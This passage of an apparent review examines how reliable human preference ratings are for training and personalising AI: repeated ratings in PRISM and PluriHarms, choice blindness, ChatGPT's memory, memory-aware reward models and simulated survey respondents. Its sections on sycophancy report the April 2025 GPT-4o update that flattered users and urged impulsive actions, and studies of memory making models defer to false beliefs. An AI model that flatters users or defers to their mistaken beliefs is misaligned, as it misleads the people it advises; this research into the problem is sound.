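The PRISM-X conversations about emotional wellbeing are the best test of transfer, since the original study had no such category. The advantage of preference training was no smaller in these conversations. But they tested which chatbot people liked talking to, and involved no decisions with anything at stake.

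Participants also stated the most they would pay for a weekly subscription to each model. They offered $0.43 more for P-RLHF than for the original Llama and $0.33 more for the pooled model, but no one had to pay. The model they wrote to first, or wrote to most, matched the favourite they named only about 30–39% of the time.

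## Repeated ratings in PRISM and PluriHarms

Some PRISM participants happened to rate the same answer more than once. Ghafouri and colleagues used these repeats to ask whether ratings reflect preferences at all. They presented the results at the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, together with an analysis of PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rated how harmful various requests to an AI would be.

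### Four kinds of response

Ghafouri and colleagues sort ratings into four kinds. One is the non-attitude, an answer from someone who has no opinion but responds anyway, perhaps to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. The idea comes from the political scientist Philip Converse, who reported in 1964 that people's answers to some political questions correlated only weakly with their own answers at another time.

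A constructed preference is one that a person puts together on the spot from whatever seems relevant. One sign of this is the preference reversal, described by Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic in 1971, in which people choose A over B when asked directly but give B the higher number on a scale. For example, someone might choose a 90% chance of £10 over a 10% chance of £90, but put a higher price on the second bet. PRISM participants scored answers on a slider, and developers turn those scores into pairwise choices. Some participants might have chosen differently if asked to compare the two answers directly.

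Measurement artefacts come from the rating process, for example when a participant misunderstands the task or doesn't read the answer. Genuine preferences reflect the rater's values or tastes, though they can be weak or unsettled.

### Identical answers with different scores

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for pairs of near-duplicate exchanges that the same PRISM participant had rated. They called a pair inconsistent if the two scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100, which was true of 136 of the 683 pairs (19.9%). In 65 of the 136, the two answers were identical, and in 44 of those 65 they also came from the same model. The researchers read and classified these 44 cases.

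| Kind of response | Cases | Example from PRISM | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | A polite reply to "Hello", rated 10, 50 and 100 | Exclude or give less weight |
| Constructed preference | 14 | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model, rated 87 and 54 | Improve the question and interpret with caution |
| Measurement artefact | 4 | A reply that only repeated the user's message, rated 47 and 1 | Fix the task or screen the raters |
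| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 | A reply agreeing with a political claim, rated 63 and 85 | Use for training |

The researchers selected all 44 cases for being inconsistent, so the 25 non-attitudes among them (57%) do not show how common non-attitudes are across all ratings. Those 25 are less than 4% of the 683 pairs. Calculating a proper rate would require the number of identical answers that participants scored consistently, which Ghafouri and colleagues do not report. The greeting alone presumably accounts for three of the 25, since three ratings form three pairs.

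The classification also depends on the subject of the exchange. The researchers counted a large change in the ratings of a greeting as a non-attitude because they could not think of a preference it might express. Their finding that all 18 inconsistencies on generic content were non-attitudes therefore follows largely from their definition. People may still have settled views on subjects such as abortion even if they have none on greetings.

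It is also unclear which other answers were on the screen, because Ghafouri and colleagues don't report them. PRISM participants saw up to four answers at once, so a participant might rate the same greeting 100 beside three clumsy replies and 50 beside three better ones. Some of these participants may therefore have ranked answers consistently while using the slider to compare the answers in front of them.

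Some of the repeated ratings may not have been made on separate occasions. One participant thanked the model for its advice and gave 100 and 50 to identical replies that mentioned investing. Few people would type the same thank-you message twice, so the two replies may have appeared side by side, and the participant may have scored one and ignored the other. Four of the published examples include a score of exactly 50, which might mean the slider was left in the middle. Even ratings made on separate occasions were probably minutes apart, because the PRISM task took 70 minutes on average, whereas Converse's respondents answered months apart.

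### Where the 56.4% comes from

Ghafouri and colleagues also report that the median PRISM participant gave inconsistent scores on 56.4% of similar pairs. They take this as evidence that inconsistency is routine, but the median is hard to reconcile with an overall rate of 19.9%.

The two PRISM figures appear to come from different sets of pairs. A robustness check with the same similarity threshold covered 43,933 PRISM pairs, of which 54.9% were inconsistent, close to the median of 56.4%. In PluriHarms, where both figures come from one set, the median (36.7%) and the overall rate (35.7%) are also close. Earlier drafts of the paper gave 26.55% as the share of PRISM participants with any inconsistent pair. If that figure describes the 683 pairs, the median participant had no inconsistent pairs.

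The larger set probably pairs ratings of answers to the same prompt, even when the answers differ. Four answers to one opening message form six pairs, so PRISM's 8,011 conversations would produce up to 48,066 such pairs. If so, the 56.4% mostly measures how often people rate one answer at least 15 points above another, which the slider is designed to record, and doesn't show that the typical participant contradicts themselves.

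### Reworded requests in PluriHarms

*PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026) asked 100 people to rate the same 150 prompts from 0 (harmless) to 100. Nobody rated a prompt twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues looked for prompts with similar meanings and found seven pairs. The same person's scores for the two prompts in a pair differed by at least 15 points in 240 of 673 comparisons (35.7%).

This figure overstates the inconsistency, because the researchers considered only three of the seven pairs equivalent. In the other four, they expected one prompt to score higher, for instance because it asked for a more graphic account of animal cruelty. The main text and the appendix define consistency on these four pairs differently, and only the appendix's definition is compatible with the total of 240. By that definition, the rater scored the more harmful prompt higher, as expected, in about 106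 of the 240 comparisons.

The three equivalent pairs are a better test. The ratings differed by no more than 15 points in 70.8% of the 281 comparisons, by 16 to 30 points in 12.5%, and by more than 30 points in 16.7%.

One of these pairs asks how to find security flaws in an app. The two versions had almost the same average score, 48.2 and 49.3, but 22.2% of raters scored them more than 30 points apart. A pooled model could ignore the wording here because individual differences cancel out, but a per-user model could lead to opposite conclusions about the same person depending on which version that person rated.

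Both prompts in another pair are requests for ways to push a nuclear reactor past its safety systems. The average score fell from 79.6 to 64.7 between versions, and one rater's score fell from 100 to 0. Ghafouri and colleagues attribute this to wording, but raters may have seen a real difference between the requests. The first version mentions ignoring alarms, while the second is about maximising power output, which could sound like ordinary engineering. A single researcher decided which prompts were equivalent.

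A survey of 15 people also tested two pairs of reworded prompts. The reported results are hard to interpret because the average shift was 17.7 points, but only about 13% of participants shifted by 15 points or more.

### Does filtering out inconsistent raters change the labels?

To measure a rater's inconsistency across PluriHarms, Ghafouri and colleagues group the prompts by theme, such as self-harm or privacy. For each theme they compute

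$$R=\frac{\text{variance of the rater's scores within the theme}}{\text{expected variance in a random group of the rater's scores}}$$

A ratio near 1 means that the rater's scores vary as much within the theme as across the whole dataset. The researchers treat this as a sign of weak or absent preferences.

A high ratio can also come from careful judgement. Li, Mire and colleagues deliberately included prompts that range from harmless to dangerous. Suppose one rater scores five self-harm prompts 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 because some seem more dangerous than others, while another gives all five 90. If both raters' scores vary equally across the whole dataset, the first rater has the higher ratio and so counts as less consistent.

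Raters with below-median ratios gave harm scores 13.2 points higher on average, and the correlation between a rater's ratio and average score was −0.65. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that unstable raters are more permissive, and that inconsistency therefore biases harm ratings. But people who consider a whole theme harmful, whatever the details of the prompt, would also have high scores and low ratios.

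Ghafouri and colleagues' most quoted result is that filtering out inconsistent raters flips the majority label for 18.6% of prompts. Their simulation repeatedly drew five raters and took the majority view of whether a prompt was harmful, with 50 as the dividing line. Compared with drawing from all raters, the label changed for 17 prompts when they drew only from the more consistent half, and for 11 when they drew only from the less consistent half. They do not give a denominator for the 18.6%, but it may combine both counts, since 28 of 150 prompts is 18.7%. If so, filtering out the inconsistent raters flips the label for 17 prompts, or 11.3%.

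Some of those flips would happen by chance, because Li, Mire and colleagues aimed for 64% of their prompts to be of intermediate harmfulness, where a majority of five raters can easily go either way. Drawing from random halves of the raters would show how many labels change by chance.

Other results from the same dataset suggest that the ratings do carry information about individuals. Li, Mire and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 100 of a person's ratings and had it predict the other 50. Its average error was 19.6 points, compared with 25.4 when it was given the group's average ratings instead. Some of this gain may come from learning how a person uses the scale, such as whether they avoid high numbers. The error was 23.3 points when GPT-4.1 was given a summary of the person's values, which it had written from the same ratings, instead of the ratings themselves.

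### Inattention and noise

The simplest explanation for contradictory ratings is inattention. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that inconsistencies persist among raters who pass attention checks and rate unambiguous items consistently. They add that inconsistency varies with the prompt's wording and subject, which random lapses would not explain. This reply is only partly convincing, because someone can pass an attention check and still rate carelessly when the prompt is a greeting. People are also probably least attentive when nothing is at stake, so inattention would vary with the subject too.

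Another objection is that developers already have tools for handling noise, such as estimating each rater's reliability. Ghafouri and colleagues answer that the four kinds of response need different treatment. Suppose one user picks the cautious answer at random half the time, and another picks it only when the question mentions a danger. A model that estimates one noise level per user may classify both as unreliable, although the second user is predictable. This argument holds even if the PluriHarms evidence for biased ratings is weak. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering or reweighting ratings would produce a better reward model.

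### Defending a choice one did not make

Psychologists have also tested how well people know their own preferences. In a 2005 experiment, Johansson and colleagues asked people to choose between photographs of faces, then secretly swapped the photographs and asked them to explain their choices. Participants noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time. This failure to notice is called choice blindness.

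Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, repeated this with AI answers. Fifty participants each made 20 choices between two answers. For four of these choices, participants were then shown the rejected answer, labelled as their selection, and asked to justify it. They reported the swap in only 18 of 200 cases. One participant had chosen an answer that traced Lucifer's title of "morning star" to the planet Venus. The swapped answer wrongly called Lucifer a planet, and the participant praised it as specific and accurate.

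Participants did not report 91% of the swaps. In 69 of these cases their justification matched the answer they had chosen, in 42 it matched the swapped answer, and in 71 it was too vague to tell. Participants therefore clearly defended a choice they had not made in 21% of all swaps. Language models did most of this sorting, and Wu reports that people checked the initial classifications.

A person who would choose the same answer every time could still miss a swap, because the page showed only one of the two answers. Missing it therefore doesn't mean that the original choice was arbitrary. Some participants may have noticed and said nothing, and 40% showed some awareness of the manipulation. The experiment also doesn't imply that 91% of ordinary preference labels are wrong, because participants made their choice before the swap.

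Wu's results are more worrying for systems that ask users to explain their choices or correct a written profile. Some people will justify whatever is attributed to them on screen. Wu also cites earlier experiments in which a false record of someone's preference influenced their later choices. Users who are shown a mistaken profile might therefore approve it, and their preferences might then shift to match it.

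Wu also tested how reversed labels affect a reward model. Reversing 10% of the training labels in a large public dataset lowered a small model's held-out accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points, and reversing 30% lowered it by 4.5. Reversing the 30% of pairs with the closest scores harmed the model far more than reversing the clearest 30%. When half the labels were reversed, so that they contained no information, the model still tended to score longer answers higher (rank correlation 0.39), which suggests that label noise can leave a model relying on surface features.

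A model fitted to one person is much more sensitive to noise. In the earlier P-TTT example, the user chooses the longer, more cautious answer four times, which gives a total of (4, 4). If one of those choices had been a careless click on the other answer, the total would have been (2, 2).

### Personalise now, or measure first?

Gârbacea draws the opposite practical conclusion from people's disagreements. In a June 2026 position paper, she argues that language models should learn personalised preferences, because any way of combining conflicting preferences favours some people over others. She cites Arrow's impossibility theorem, which shows that no rule for combining rankings can meet a short list of reasonable conditions, though she accepts that it doesn't apply directly to RLHF. A user with minority tastes in formality, detail and style is badly served on all three, and surveys showing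 that most users are satisfied can hide this. She would let style and tone vary between users, but not factual accuracy or safety.

Gârbacea answers the objection that preferences are unstable by arguing that some are more stable than others. She considers communication style, expertise and interests fairly stable, but expects urgency, risk tolerance and the desired depth of information to change with the situation. On this view, instability is a reason to build more sophisticated models. She cites no measurements for this division, and her treatment of risk tolerance is ambiguous because she elsewhere lists it among values and beliefs.

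Her answer works better for constructed preferences than for non-attitudes. If a user wants short answers when busy and long ones at other times, a model given the situation can predict both. If the user has no preference, a more sophisticated model has more ways to fit noise. Ghafouri and colleagues want developers to establish that each person has a stable preference before trying to learn it, though they do not oppose personalisation where people's values really differ.

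A retest could help to settle the disagreement. Let $V_{\text{people}}$ be how much people's usual ratings of an answer vary from person to person, and $V_{\text{repeat}}$ how much one person's ratings vary when they rate it again. Reliability is then

$$\rho=\frac{V_{\text{people}}}{V_{\text{people}}+V_{\text{repeat}}}$$

Suppose the average rating of an answer is 50 and a user gives it 90. If the two variances are 300 and 100, $\rho$ is 0.75 and the best guess for the user's next rating is 80. If they are 100 and 300, $\rho$ is 0.25 and the best guess is 60. The higher $\rho$ is, the stronger the case for fitting a model to the individual rather than staying close to the average. To test Gârbacea's reply, researchers would also record the situation in which each rating was given. If knowing the situation makes $V_{\text{repeat}}$ much smaller, a better model could learn how the user's ratings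 vary with it.

Agreement between groups can't replace repeated ratings from the same person. *LLMAdBench* (2026) split ratings of advertisements in AI answers into random halves and found reliability of 0.966 or higher, but an average can be stable even when individual raters are not. In a small three-day retest in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people preferred the same answer in 68% of comparisons. Judgements of fact may be steadier than judgements of taste. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated how similar two answers were, and every repeated rating was within one point of the first on a five-point scale. But one point is a quarter of that scale's range, so some of these repeats might fail the 15-point test that Ghafouri and colleagues applied to PRISM.

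Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that large rating projects repeat 5–8% of items, with at least 20 other items before each repeat, and estimate that 500 repeats would add $250 to a $5,000 budget. They also say that judging one person's consistency takes at least 15–20 repeats. PRISM participants rated just under 50 answers each on average, so repeating 8% would give a typical person only about four repeats. Researchers could combine those repeats across participants to find out which kinds of question get stable ratings, but they would need many more ratings from each participant to find out who rates consistently.

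## ChatGPT's memory and whether users prefer personalised answers

OpenAI tailors ChatGPT to each of its hundreds of millions of users with notes instead of reward features or adapters. Users write some of the notes, and ChatGPT writes the rest from their conversations. An accurate note may not lead to answers that the user prefers.

### From written instructions to a summary that revises itself

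In July 2023, OpenAI introduced custom instructions, which let users describe themselves and how they want ChatGPT to respond. A teacher, for example, need not keep repeating that she teaches third-grade science. According to OpenAI's *Custom instructions for ChatGPT* (2023), the model considers these instructions every time it responds. Willison (2023) reported wording that another developer had extracted from ChatGPT's system prompt, the text that OpenAI places ahead of each conversation. It described the instructions to the model as a user profile that was irrelevant to 99% of requests.

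Saved memories followed in 2024. OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (2024) explains that users can ask ChatGPT to remember something or let it pick up details itself. Willison, in a piece also titled *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT*, found that the model saves a note by sending it to a tool called "bio", and that the note then appears as text in later conversations.

The notes tended to go out of date. In April 2025, OpenAI let ChatGPT draw on all of a user's past conversations as well. According to OpenAI's *Dreaming*, a background process does this by curating memories from the chat history. OpenAI began releasing a more capable version to paying users in the United States on 4 June 2026, according to Thurrott's *OpenAI is Improving How ChatGPT's Memory Works*. This version keeps a summary of the user and revises it over time. For example, "You're going to Singapore in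 July" becomes "You went to Singapore in July 2026" after the trip.

Users can read and correct this summary. According to OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT*, however, the summary may omit details ChatGPT can still use, and memory can also draw on files and connected apps such as Gmail. Correcting every line of the summary may therefore leave a mistaken inference in place elsewhere.

None of these pages mentions a model trained for one user. Custom instructions and saved memories add text to the prompt. OpenAI has published less about how the 2026 system works, but it describes what the system produces as context for conversations, which suggests that this is also added to the prompt. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites system prompts extracted from several commercial assistants as evidence that such assistants usually work this way. OpenAI may also train on a user's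 chats and memories if the "Improve the model for everyone" setting is on. As the name suggests, that training changes the model that all users share.

ChatGPT's memory improved between 2025 and 2026 on OpenAI's own tests, according to Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization*. Recall of facts rose from 67.9% to 82.8%, adherence to preferences from 55.3% to 71.3%, and accuracy as time passes from 52.2% to 75.1%. In OpenAI's example of the preference test, a vegetarian asks for meal ideas and should get vegetarian ones. A test like this measures whether ChatGPT acts on a preference it has on record, but not whether the record is right or whether the user likes the answer better.

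Facts in a summary are also easier to keep current than attitudes. A trip has an end date, after which the system can revise its note. If a user becomes more willing to take risks after paying off a mortgage, the change has no set date, and the user may never mention it.

### What ChatGPT writes down

Dash, Wu and colleagues examined the notes in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026). They recruited 80 regular ChatGPT users, mostly from Europe and the United States. The users downloaded their chat histories using their rights under European data-protection law, then donated them to the study. The histories of 65 users contained 2,050 saved memories in total. These came from the older "bio" tool, so the results may not apply to the 2026 summary.

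ChatGPT created 96% of the memories without a detectable request. The researchers searched the triggering messages for words such as "remember", "save" and "forget", and found an explicit request in only 84 cases. They would have missed requests phrased in other ways, but probably too few to change the overall finding.

GPT-4o classified 52% of the memories as containing psychological information. Of those, 73% (about 38% of all the memories) recorded a desire, a category that covers preferences, wishes and goals. Dash and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT mainly stores lasting characteristics, but they assume that desires are durable and did not check whether users still had the same ones later.

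The researchers also report that 84% of memories are grounded in what users wrote. This figure appears to be the average share of a memory's words that occur somewhere in the user's history, including earlier memories. The share falls to 47% when the comparison covers only the message that triggered the memory. GPT-4o's ratings are more informative. It rated 77% of memories as stated or paraphrased from the user's history, 14% as logical inferences, 5% as weakly supported and 4% as unsupported. Some of the unsupported memories may have come from uploaded files that GPT-4o did not have access to.

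When one user asked for "bands like Nirvana", ChatGPT saved the note "User likes Nirvana." The inference is reasonable, but the user might have been making a playlist for someone else. The note doesn't record how strong the preference is or how many conversations support it. By contrast, a reward-feature model assigns the preference a weight, and some versions also estimate how uncertain that weight is.

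ChatGPT also saved a memory that a user "has a fear of failure", particularly in major career decisions. This note is easy to read too broadly, as is a written profile that calls someone cautious, because it concerns one area of life and may reflect only one difficult week.

### Do people prefer answers that use their memories?

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* tested this with 87 people's own questions and memories. Participants ran a prompt in their ChatGPT accounts to produce a profile and a list of recent questions, then added events from the past month. For each question, the researchers' system retrieved nine memories. GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro or Claude Opus 5 then answered the question once with the memories and once without.

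Participants saw the two answers side by side and chose which they would rather receive, on a five-point scale from "A much better" to "B much better". After removing failed attention checks and other unreliable responses, the researchers had 821 judgements, including 148 ties. They also varied how strongly the prompt encouraged the model to use memories. In the conservative version, they told the model to use a memory only if it would meaningfully improve the answer. In the ordinary version, they told it to use relevant memories, and in the aggressive version, to look for connections to the user's life in every question.

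| Prompting style | Preferred answer without memory | Preferred answer with memory | About the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 40.6% | 43.3% | 16.1% |
| Ordinary | 41.9% | 38.7% | 19.4% |
| Aggressive | 49.3% | 34.6% | 16.2% |

With ordinary prompting, memory made no clear difference to which answer people preferred. The gap was 3.2 percentage points, which would be within the margin of error even if all 821 judgements had used that style. The aggressive style did worse, with a gap of 14.7 points. If the judgements were split evenly between the three styles, the margin of error for that gap would be about 11 points, or somewhat more because each participant made several judgements.

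These percentages cover only the 15 candidate pairs per participant in which, according to an automated evaluator, memory changed the answer most. They do not describe everyday use, where memory may often change nothing. The researchers also built their own profiles and prompts rather than testing ChatGPT's memory feature.

Two examples show that participants did not always prefer an answer that used a relevant memory. One participant asked whether to watch "them" in one sitting or over several evenings. The memories mentioned a Spider-Man trilogy, so the model could work out what "them" meant, and the participant slightly preferred the answer with memory. Another asked when to work on a presentation due the next day. The answer with memory suggested noon, because the profile described the user as most productive then, but this participant much preferred the answer without memory, which was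 longer and gave a fuller plan. Neither participant explained their choice.

The results also depended on which model wrote the answers. With ordinary prompting, people preferred the answer with memory for GPT-5.2 (44.1% to 34.9%) and Claude Opus 5 (48.1% to 36.5%), but the answer without it for Gemini 3.1 Pro (59.5% to 30.7%). Either these figures and the ordinary row in the table cover different judgements, or one set contains an error, because no mixture of the three models would produce both the 19.4% ties and the 38.7% support for memory in that row.

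### Automatic judges favour personalisation

Developers often use language models to judge personalised answers. Li and colleagues, for example, used GPT-4o as the judge when they tested P-RLHF. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* compared the judgements of such models with those of the participants on 291 pairs in which the participant had called one answer "much better".

| Judge | Chose the answer with memory | Agreed with the participant |
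|---|---|---|
| Participants | 45.0% | – |
| GPT-5.2, shown the memories | 67.2% | 58.1% |
| Skywork reward model, shown the memories | 81.1% | 52.9% |
| Skywork reward model, not shown them | 19.6% | 58.8% |

Always choosing the answer without memory would have agreed with participants 55.0% of the time, so these judges were little better than a fixed rule. The Skywork model's reversal suggests that it gives higher scores to answers that match the personal details in its input, whether or not those details help. A developer who used such a judge to tune an assistant would probably end up with one that mentions the user's life too often, and the judge would score this as an improvement.

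The researchers then fitted their own reward model. They used a language model to propose criteria that might explain examples of participants' choices. The fitted version described in most detail had 12 features, three about memory use and nine about general qualities such as length and format. The researchers used logistic regression to give each feature a weight. As in the reward-feature model, the score is a weighted sum, but here all participants share one set of weights. The model therefore predicts how people in general will judge a personalised answer, and does not learn an individual user's taste.

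The model predicted 72.8% of choices by participants who were not in its training data. It predicted 62.5% with only the memory features and 67.0% with only the general features. The two largest weights were for surface features, namely having more headings and being longer. Relevant memories and justified assumptions about the user also counted in an answer's favour, while unwarranted assumptions counted against it.

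The 55.0% baseline makes the fitted model look better than it is. The paper's results for each answer-writing model imply that a rule of choosing the answer written with memory for GPT-5.2 and Claude, and the one without for Gemini, would have been right on 187 of the 291 pairs, or 64.3%. The rule was chosen with the results known, but it uses no information about the user, the question or the memories. The fitted model improved on this rule most for GPT-5.2's answers, where its accuracy was 66.0%, compared with 51.8% for the rule.

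### The limit that inconsistency sets on prediction

Even a perfect model of a user cannot predict choices that the user makes partly at random. A retest shows roughly how large this limit on accuracy is. Ten participants judged some of the same pairs of answers again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices, and preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 cases (68%).

Suppose that a person picks their usual favourite with probability $p$ on each occasion, and that the two choices are independent. They agree if the person picks the favourite both times or the other answer both times, so

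$$p^2+(1-p)^2=0.68$$

This gives $p=0.80$, so the best possible model, which always predicts the favourite, is right 80% of the time. Two noisy choices agree less often than one noisy choice agrees with the favourite, because either of the two can differ from the favourite.

The calculation assumes that every pair is equally hard to decide. To drop that assumption, write the chance of picking the favourite in pair $i$ as $(1+x_i)/2$, where $x_i$ is 0 for a coin toss and 1 for a choice the person always makes. Then

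$$\text{agreement}=\frac{1+\overline{x^2}}{2},\qquad \text{best accuracy}=\frac{1+\overline{x}}{2}$$

where the bars denote averages over pairs. Agreement of 68% means that the average of $x^2$ is 0.36. The average of $x$ then cannot exceed the square root of 0.36, which is 0.6, and cannot be lower than 0.36, because squaring a number between 0 and 1 never makes it larger. The best possible accuracy therefore lies between 68% and 80%.

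The lower limit applies if people have a fixed preference in 36% of pairs and choose at random in the other 64%. A perfect model would then predict all of the first group and, on average, half of the second, for an accuracy of 68%. The upper limit applies if every preference is equally firm. Both cases produce the same retest result. Repeating each pair several times would help to distinguish them, because in the first case only the answers to the random pairs would keep changing.

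*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* describes its 72.8% accuracy as approaching the retest agreement of 73.9% for choices that participants had first marked "much better". But retest agreement is the lowest possible value for the limit on accuracy. The same calculation puts the limit for these strong preferences between 74% and 85%, so a better model might gain one to twelve points.

The sample is too small for a more precise estimate. For 51 agreements out of 75, the 95% margin of error is about 11 points, which puts the true agreement between 57% and 79%. The limit on accuracy could then be anywhere from 57% to 88%. For the strong preferences, 34 agreements out of 46 give a margin of about 13 points. Both margins are calculated as if the repeated choices were independent, but only ten people made those choices, so the real uncertainty is larger.

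All 75 original choices favoured one answer, but participants could switch to "about the same" on the repeat, and the paper does not explain how these ties were counted. If they were counted as disagreements, the formula for two options makes people look more erratic than they are. Participants who remembered their first choice would instead look more consistent than they are.

The limit also applies only to models whose inputs are the user and the pair of answers. A model that is also given information about the situation could exceed the limit if some preferences change with the situation, as Gârbacea expects.

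### When feedback rewards agreement

Some feedback is consistent but still a poor guide to what helps the user. People often like being told they are right, so a model trained on their approval can become sycophantic, meaning it agrees with or flatters users more than the facts justify. Participants in PRISM-X rated more flattering answers higher.

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

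The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. As a made-up example, suppose a user shares a weak business plan. The main reward gives a frank answer 1.0 and a flattering one 0.4, while the feedback reward gives them 0.3 and 0.8. If both rewards count equally, the frank answer scores higher, 1.3 to 1.2. If the feedback reward counts one and a half times as much, the flattering answer scores higher, 1.6 to 1.45, and training pushes the model towards flattery even though the main reward has not changed.

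OpenAI's checks before the release did not stop the update. The automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update anyway. In a shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI concluded that it had focused too much on short-term feedback, and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. It published no figures for the effect of each change, so outsiders cannot tell how much the thumbs-up data contributed.

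These ratings are more realistic than most data in this field because they came from real users reacting to answers they had asked for. However, they recorded only how users felt about an answer at the time. A user who gives a thumbs-up to praise for a business plan might later wish the model had been frank if the business fails.

The feedback reward pooled everyone's ratings, but memory can make agreement more personal by giving the model information about what a particular user believes. OpenAI reported that memory had worsened sycophancy in some cases, but it had no evidence of a broad effect. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) defines this problem as relying on a remembered belief, preference or decision when the task calls for factual evidence or newer information, or when the memory does not apply.

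An assistant that advises on risk must distinguish a user's preferences from her beliefs. Suppose ChatGPT has saved two notes about a user, "is comfortable with large swings in investments" and "thinks house prices never fall". The first is a preference and a good reason to suggest a riskier portfolio. The second is a false belief about the odds, which the assistant should correct before she borrows to buy a second home. The model receives both notes as sentences about the user, and if it defers to both, it will recommend more risk than she would accept if she knew the facts.

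*Recalling Too Well* (2026) tested whether memory makes such deference more likely. The researchers generated conversations in which a user expresses a misconception, then compared models that had a memory system with models that read the full earlier chat. Memory increased sycophancy across three memory systems and five language models, and much of the increase came from the step that extracts notes from the conversation. One plausible reason is that the notes keep the user's claim but omit the doubts and corrections.

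Pulipaka and colleagues tested 18 models on 200 neutral questions, each accompanied by memories of the user's beliefs or identity. The median model gave a sycophantic answer to 97% of them. On another 200 questions, memories from an unrelated part of the user's life distorted 53% of the median model's answers, for example by bringing someone's schooling into medical advice. These rates are a poor guide to ordinary conversations, because the researchers used a search algorithm to find combinations of memories and questions that made models fail. The results still show that the weakness is common to many models, since the final questions also had to cause failures in models that weren't used in the search.

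A model that ignored every memory would pass both of these tests, so the researchers added 100 questions that a model could answer well only by using its memories. GPT-5.2 had the lowest failure rates on the first two sets, while Claude Opus 4.5 did best on the third. Across all the models, how well a model used helpful memories was only weakly related to how well it ignored the others.

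## Simulated survey respondents checked against the person's own second answers

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* used repeated choices from only ten people. Researchers who simulate survey respondents have retested more than a thousand people at a time. They give a language model detailed information about a real person, have it answer questions as that person would, and compare its answers with the person's. Many of them call such a simulation a digital twin. Retesting people lets the researchers compare a simulation's mistakes with the person's own inconsistency.

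### Interviews with a thousand people

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) simulated 1,052 American adults in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, first released as *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*. The current version uses Claude Opus 5.5, a 2026 model.

An AI interviewer spoke with each participant for about two hours, asking for their life story and their views on social issues. Participants then answered the core questions of the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes, took a personality test and played five economic games for real money. Two weeks later they repeated the survey, test and games. The researchers put the interview transcript, the survey answers or both into the model's prompt. They left out the answer the model had to predict, and dropped test questions that overlapped with the interview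 or other survey questions.

A simulation that matches 70% of someone's answers could be poor or nearly perfect, depending on how often the person would repeat those answers. Normalised accuracy takes this into account:

$$\text{normalised accuracy}=\frac{\text{share of the person's answers that the simulation matches}}{\text{share of the answers that the person repeats later}}$$

Suppose someone answers 100 questions and gives the same answer to 80 of them two weeks later. If the simulation matches 68 of the original answers, its normalised accuracy is 68/80, or 85%. According to *Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025), simulations in 2024 had the same headline figure, reproducing survey answers 85% as accurately as the participants did themselves.

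The table gives the newer results. The middle column divides each survey figure by the participants' own 79.5%.

| Source of the prediction | Survey answers matched | Normalised | Average error in the games (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% | 44% | 0.39 |
| Same guess for everyone | 59.3% | 75% | 0.28 |
| Simulation from demographics | 60.4% | 76% | 0.27 |
| Simulation from the interview | 69.4% | 87% | 0.28 |
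| Simulation from interview and survey | 72.8% | 92% | 0.29 |
| The person, two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% | 0.21 |

Normalised accuracy makes weak predictions look good. Predicting the most common answer to each question for everyone scores 75% without using any information about the individual. A more informative measure is how much of the gap between that score and the retest score a simulation closes. The best simulation closes about two-thirds of the gap, and the one based on demographics closes about a twentieth.

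Normalised accuracy can also exceed 100%. With the 68% retest agreement in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, a perfect model could be right up to 80% of the time, which is a normalised accuracy of 118% (80/68).

The gain from the interviews seems to come mostly from what people said rather than how they said it. When Park and colleagues replaced the transcripts with bullet-point summaries, accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 68.7%. A conventional statistical model, trained on other participants' answers to the same questions, did as well as the best simulation, at 72.6%, but only the language model can answer a question that no other participant has answered.

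### Survey answers and economic games

Interviews and surveys did not improve predictions of participants' choices in the games. All the simulations did about as well as predicting the average choice for everyone, which is a lenient standard because predicting the median gives a smaller average error. A version of the open-weight model Qwen3.5-27B trained on other participants' choices reduced the error to 0.24, but it predicted the same choice for nearly everyone.

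The participants were hard to predict partly because their own choices moved by 0.21 of the scale on average between the two sessions, which is three-quarters of the error from predicting the mean. Their choices in one session still predicted those in the other better than any simulation did, so the simulations had room to improve. The simulated players also chose the option that earned them the most money more often than real players did, and giving the model an interview didn't correct this. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may reveal the values people express without showing how they act on them when incentives change.

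The games involve sharing money with a stranger, trusting a stranger, repaying trust, contributing to a common fund and deciding whether to cooperate. The poor results show that a simulation can predict someone's opinions accurately but still predict poorly what that person does with money. Because the games measure how people treat others, the results don't show that a simulation would do badly on lotteries.

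### Twin-2K-500 and 19 new studies

Toubia and colleagues built a public dataset for the same purpose. In early 2025, 2,058 Americans answered 500 questions over three sessions, covering their background, personality, cognitive abilities and economic preferences. The researchers held back 17 tasks, made up of 16 well-known experiments on judgement and a set of 40 buying decisions. Participants repeated these tasks in a fourth session two to four weeks later.

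For questions with a numerical scale, accuracy is one minus the error divided by the range of the scale. On a scale from 1 to 7, an answer of 6 scores 83% if the person said 5. Participants matched their own earlier answers with 81.7% accuracy. The simulations reached about 72%, a normalised accuracy of 88%.

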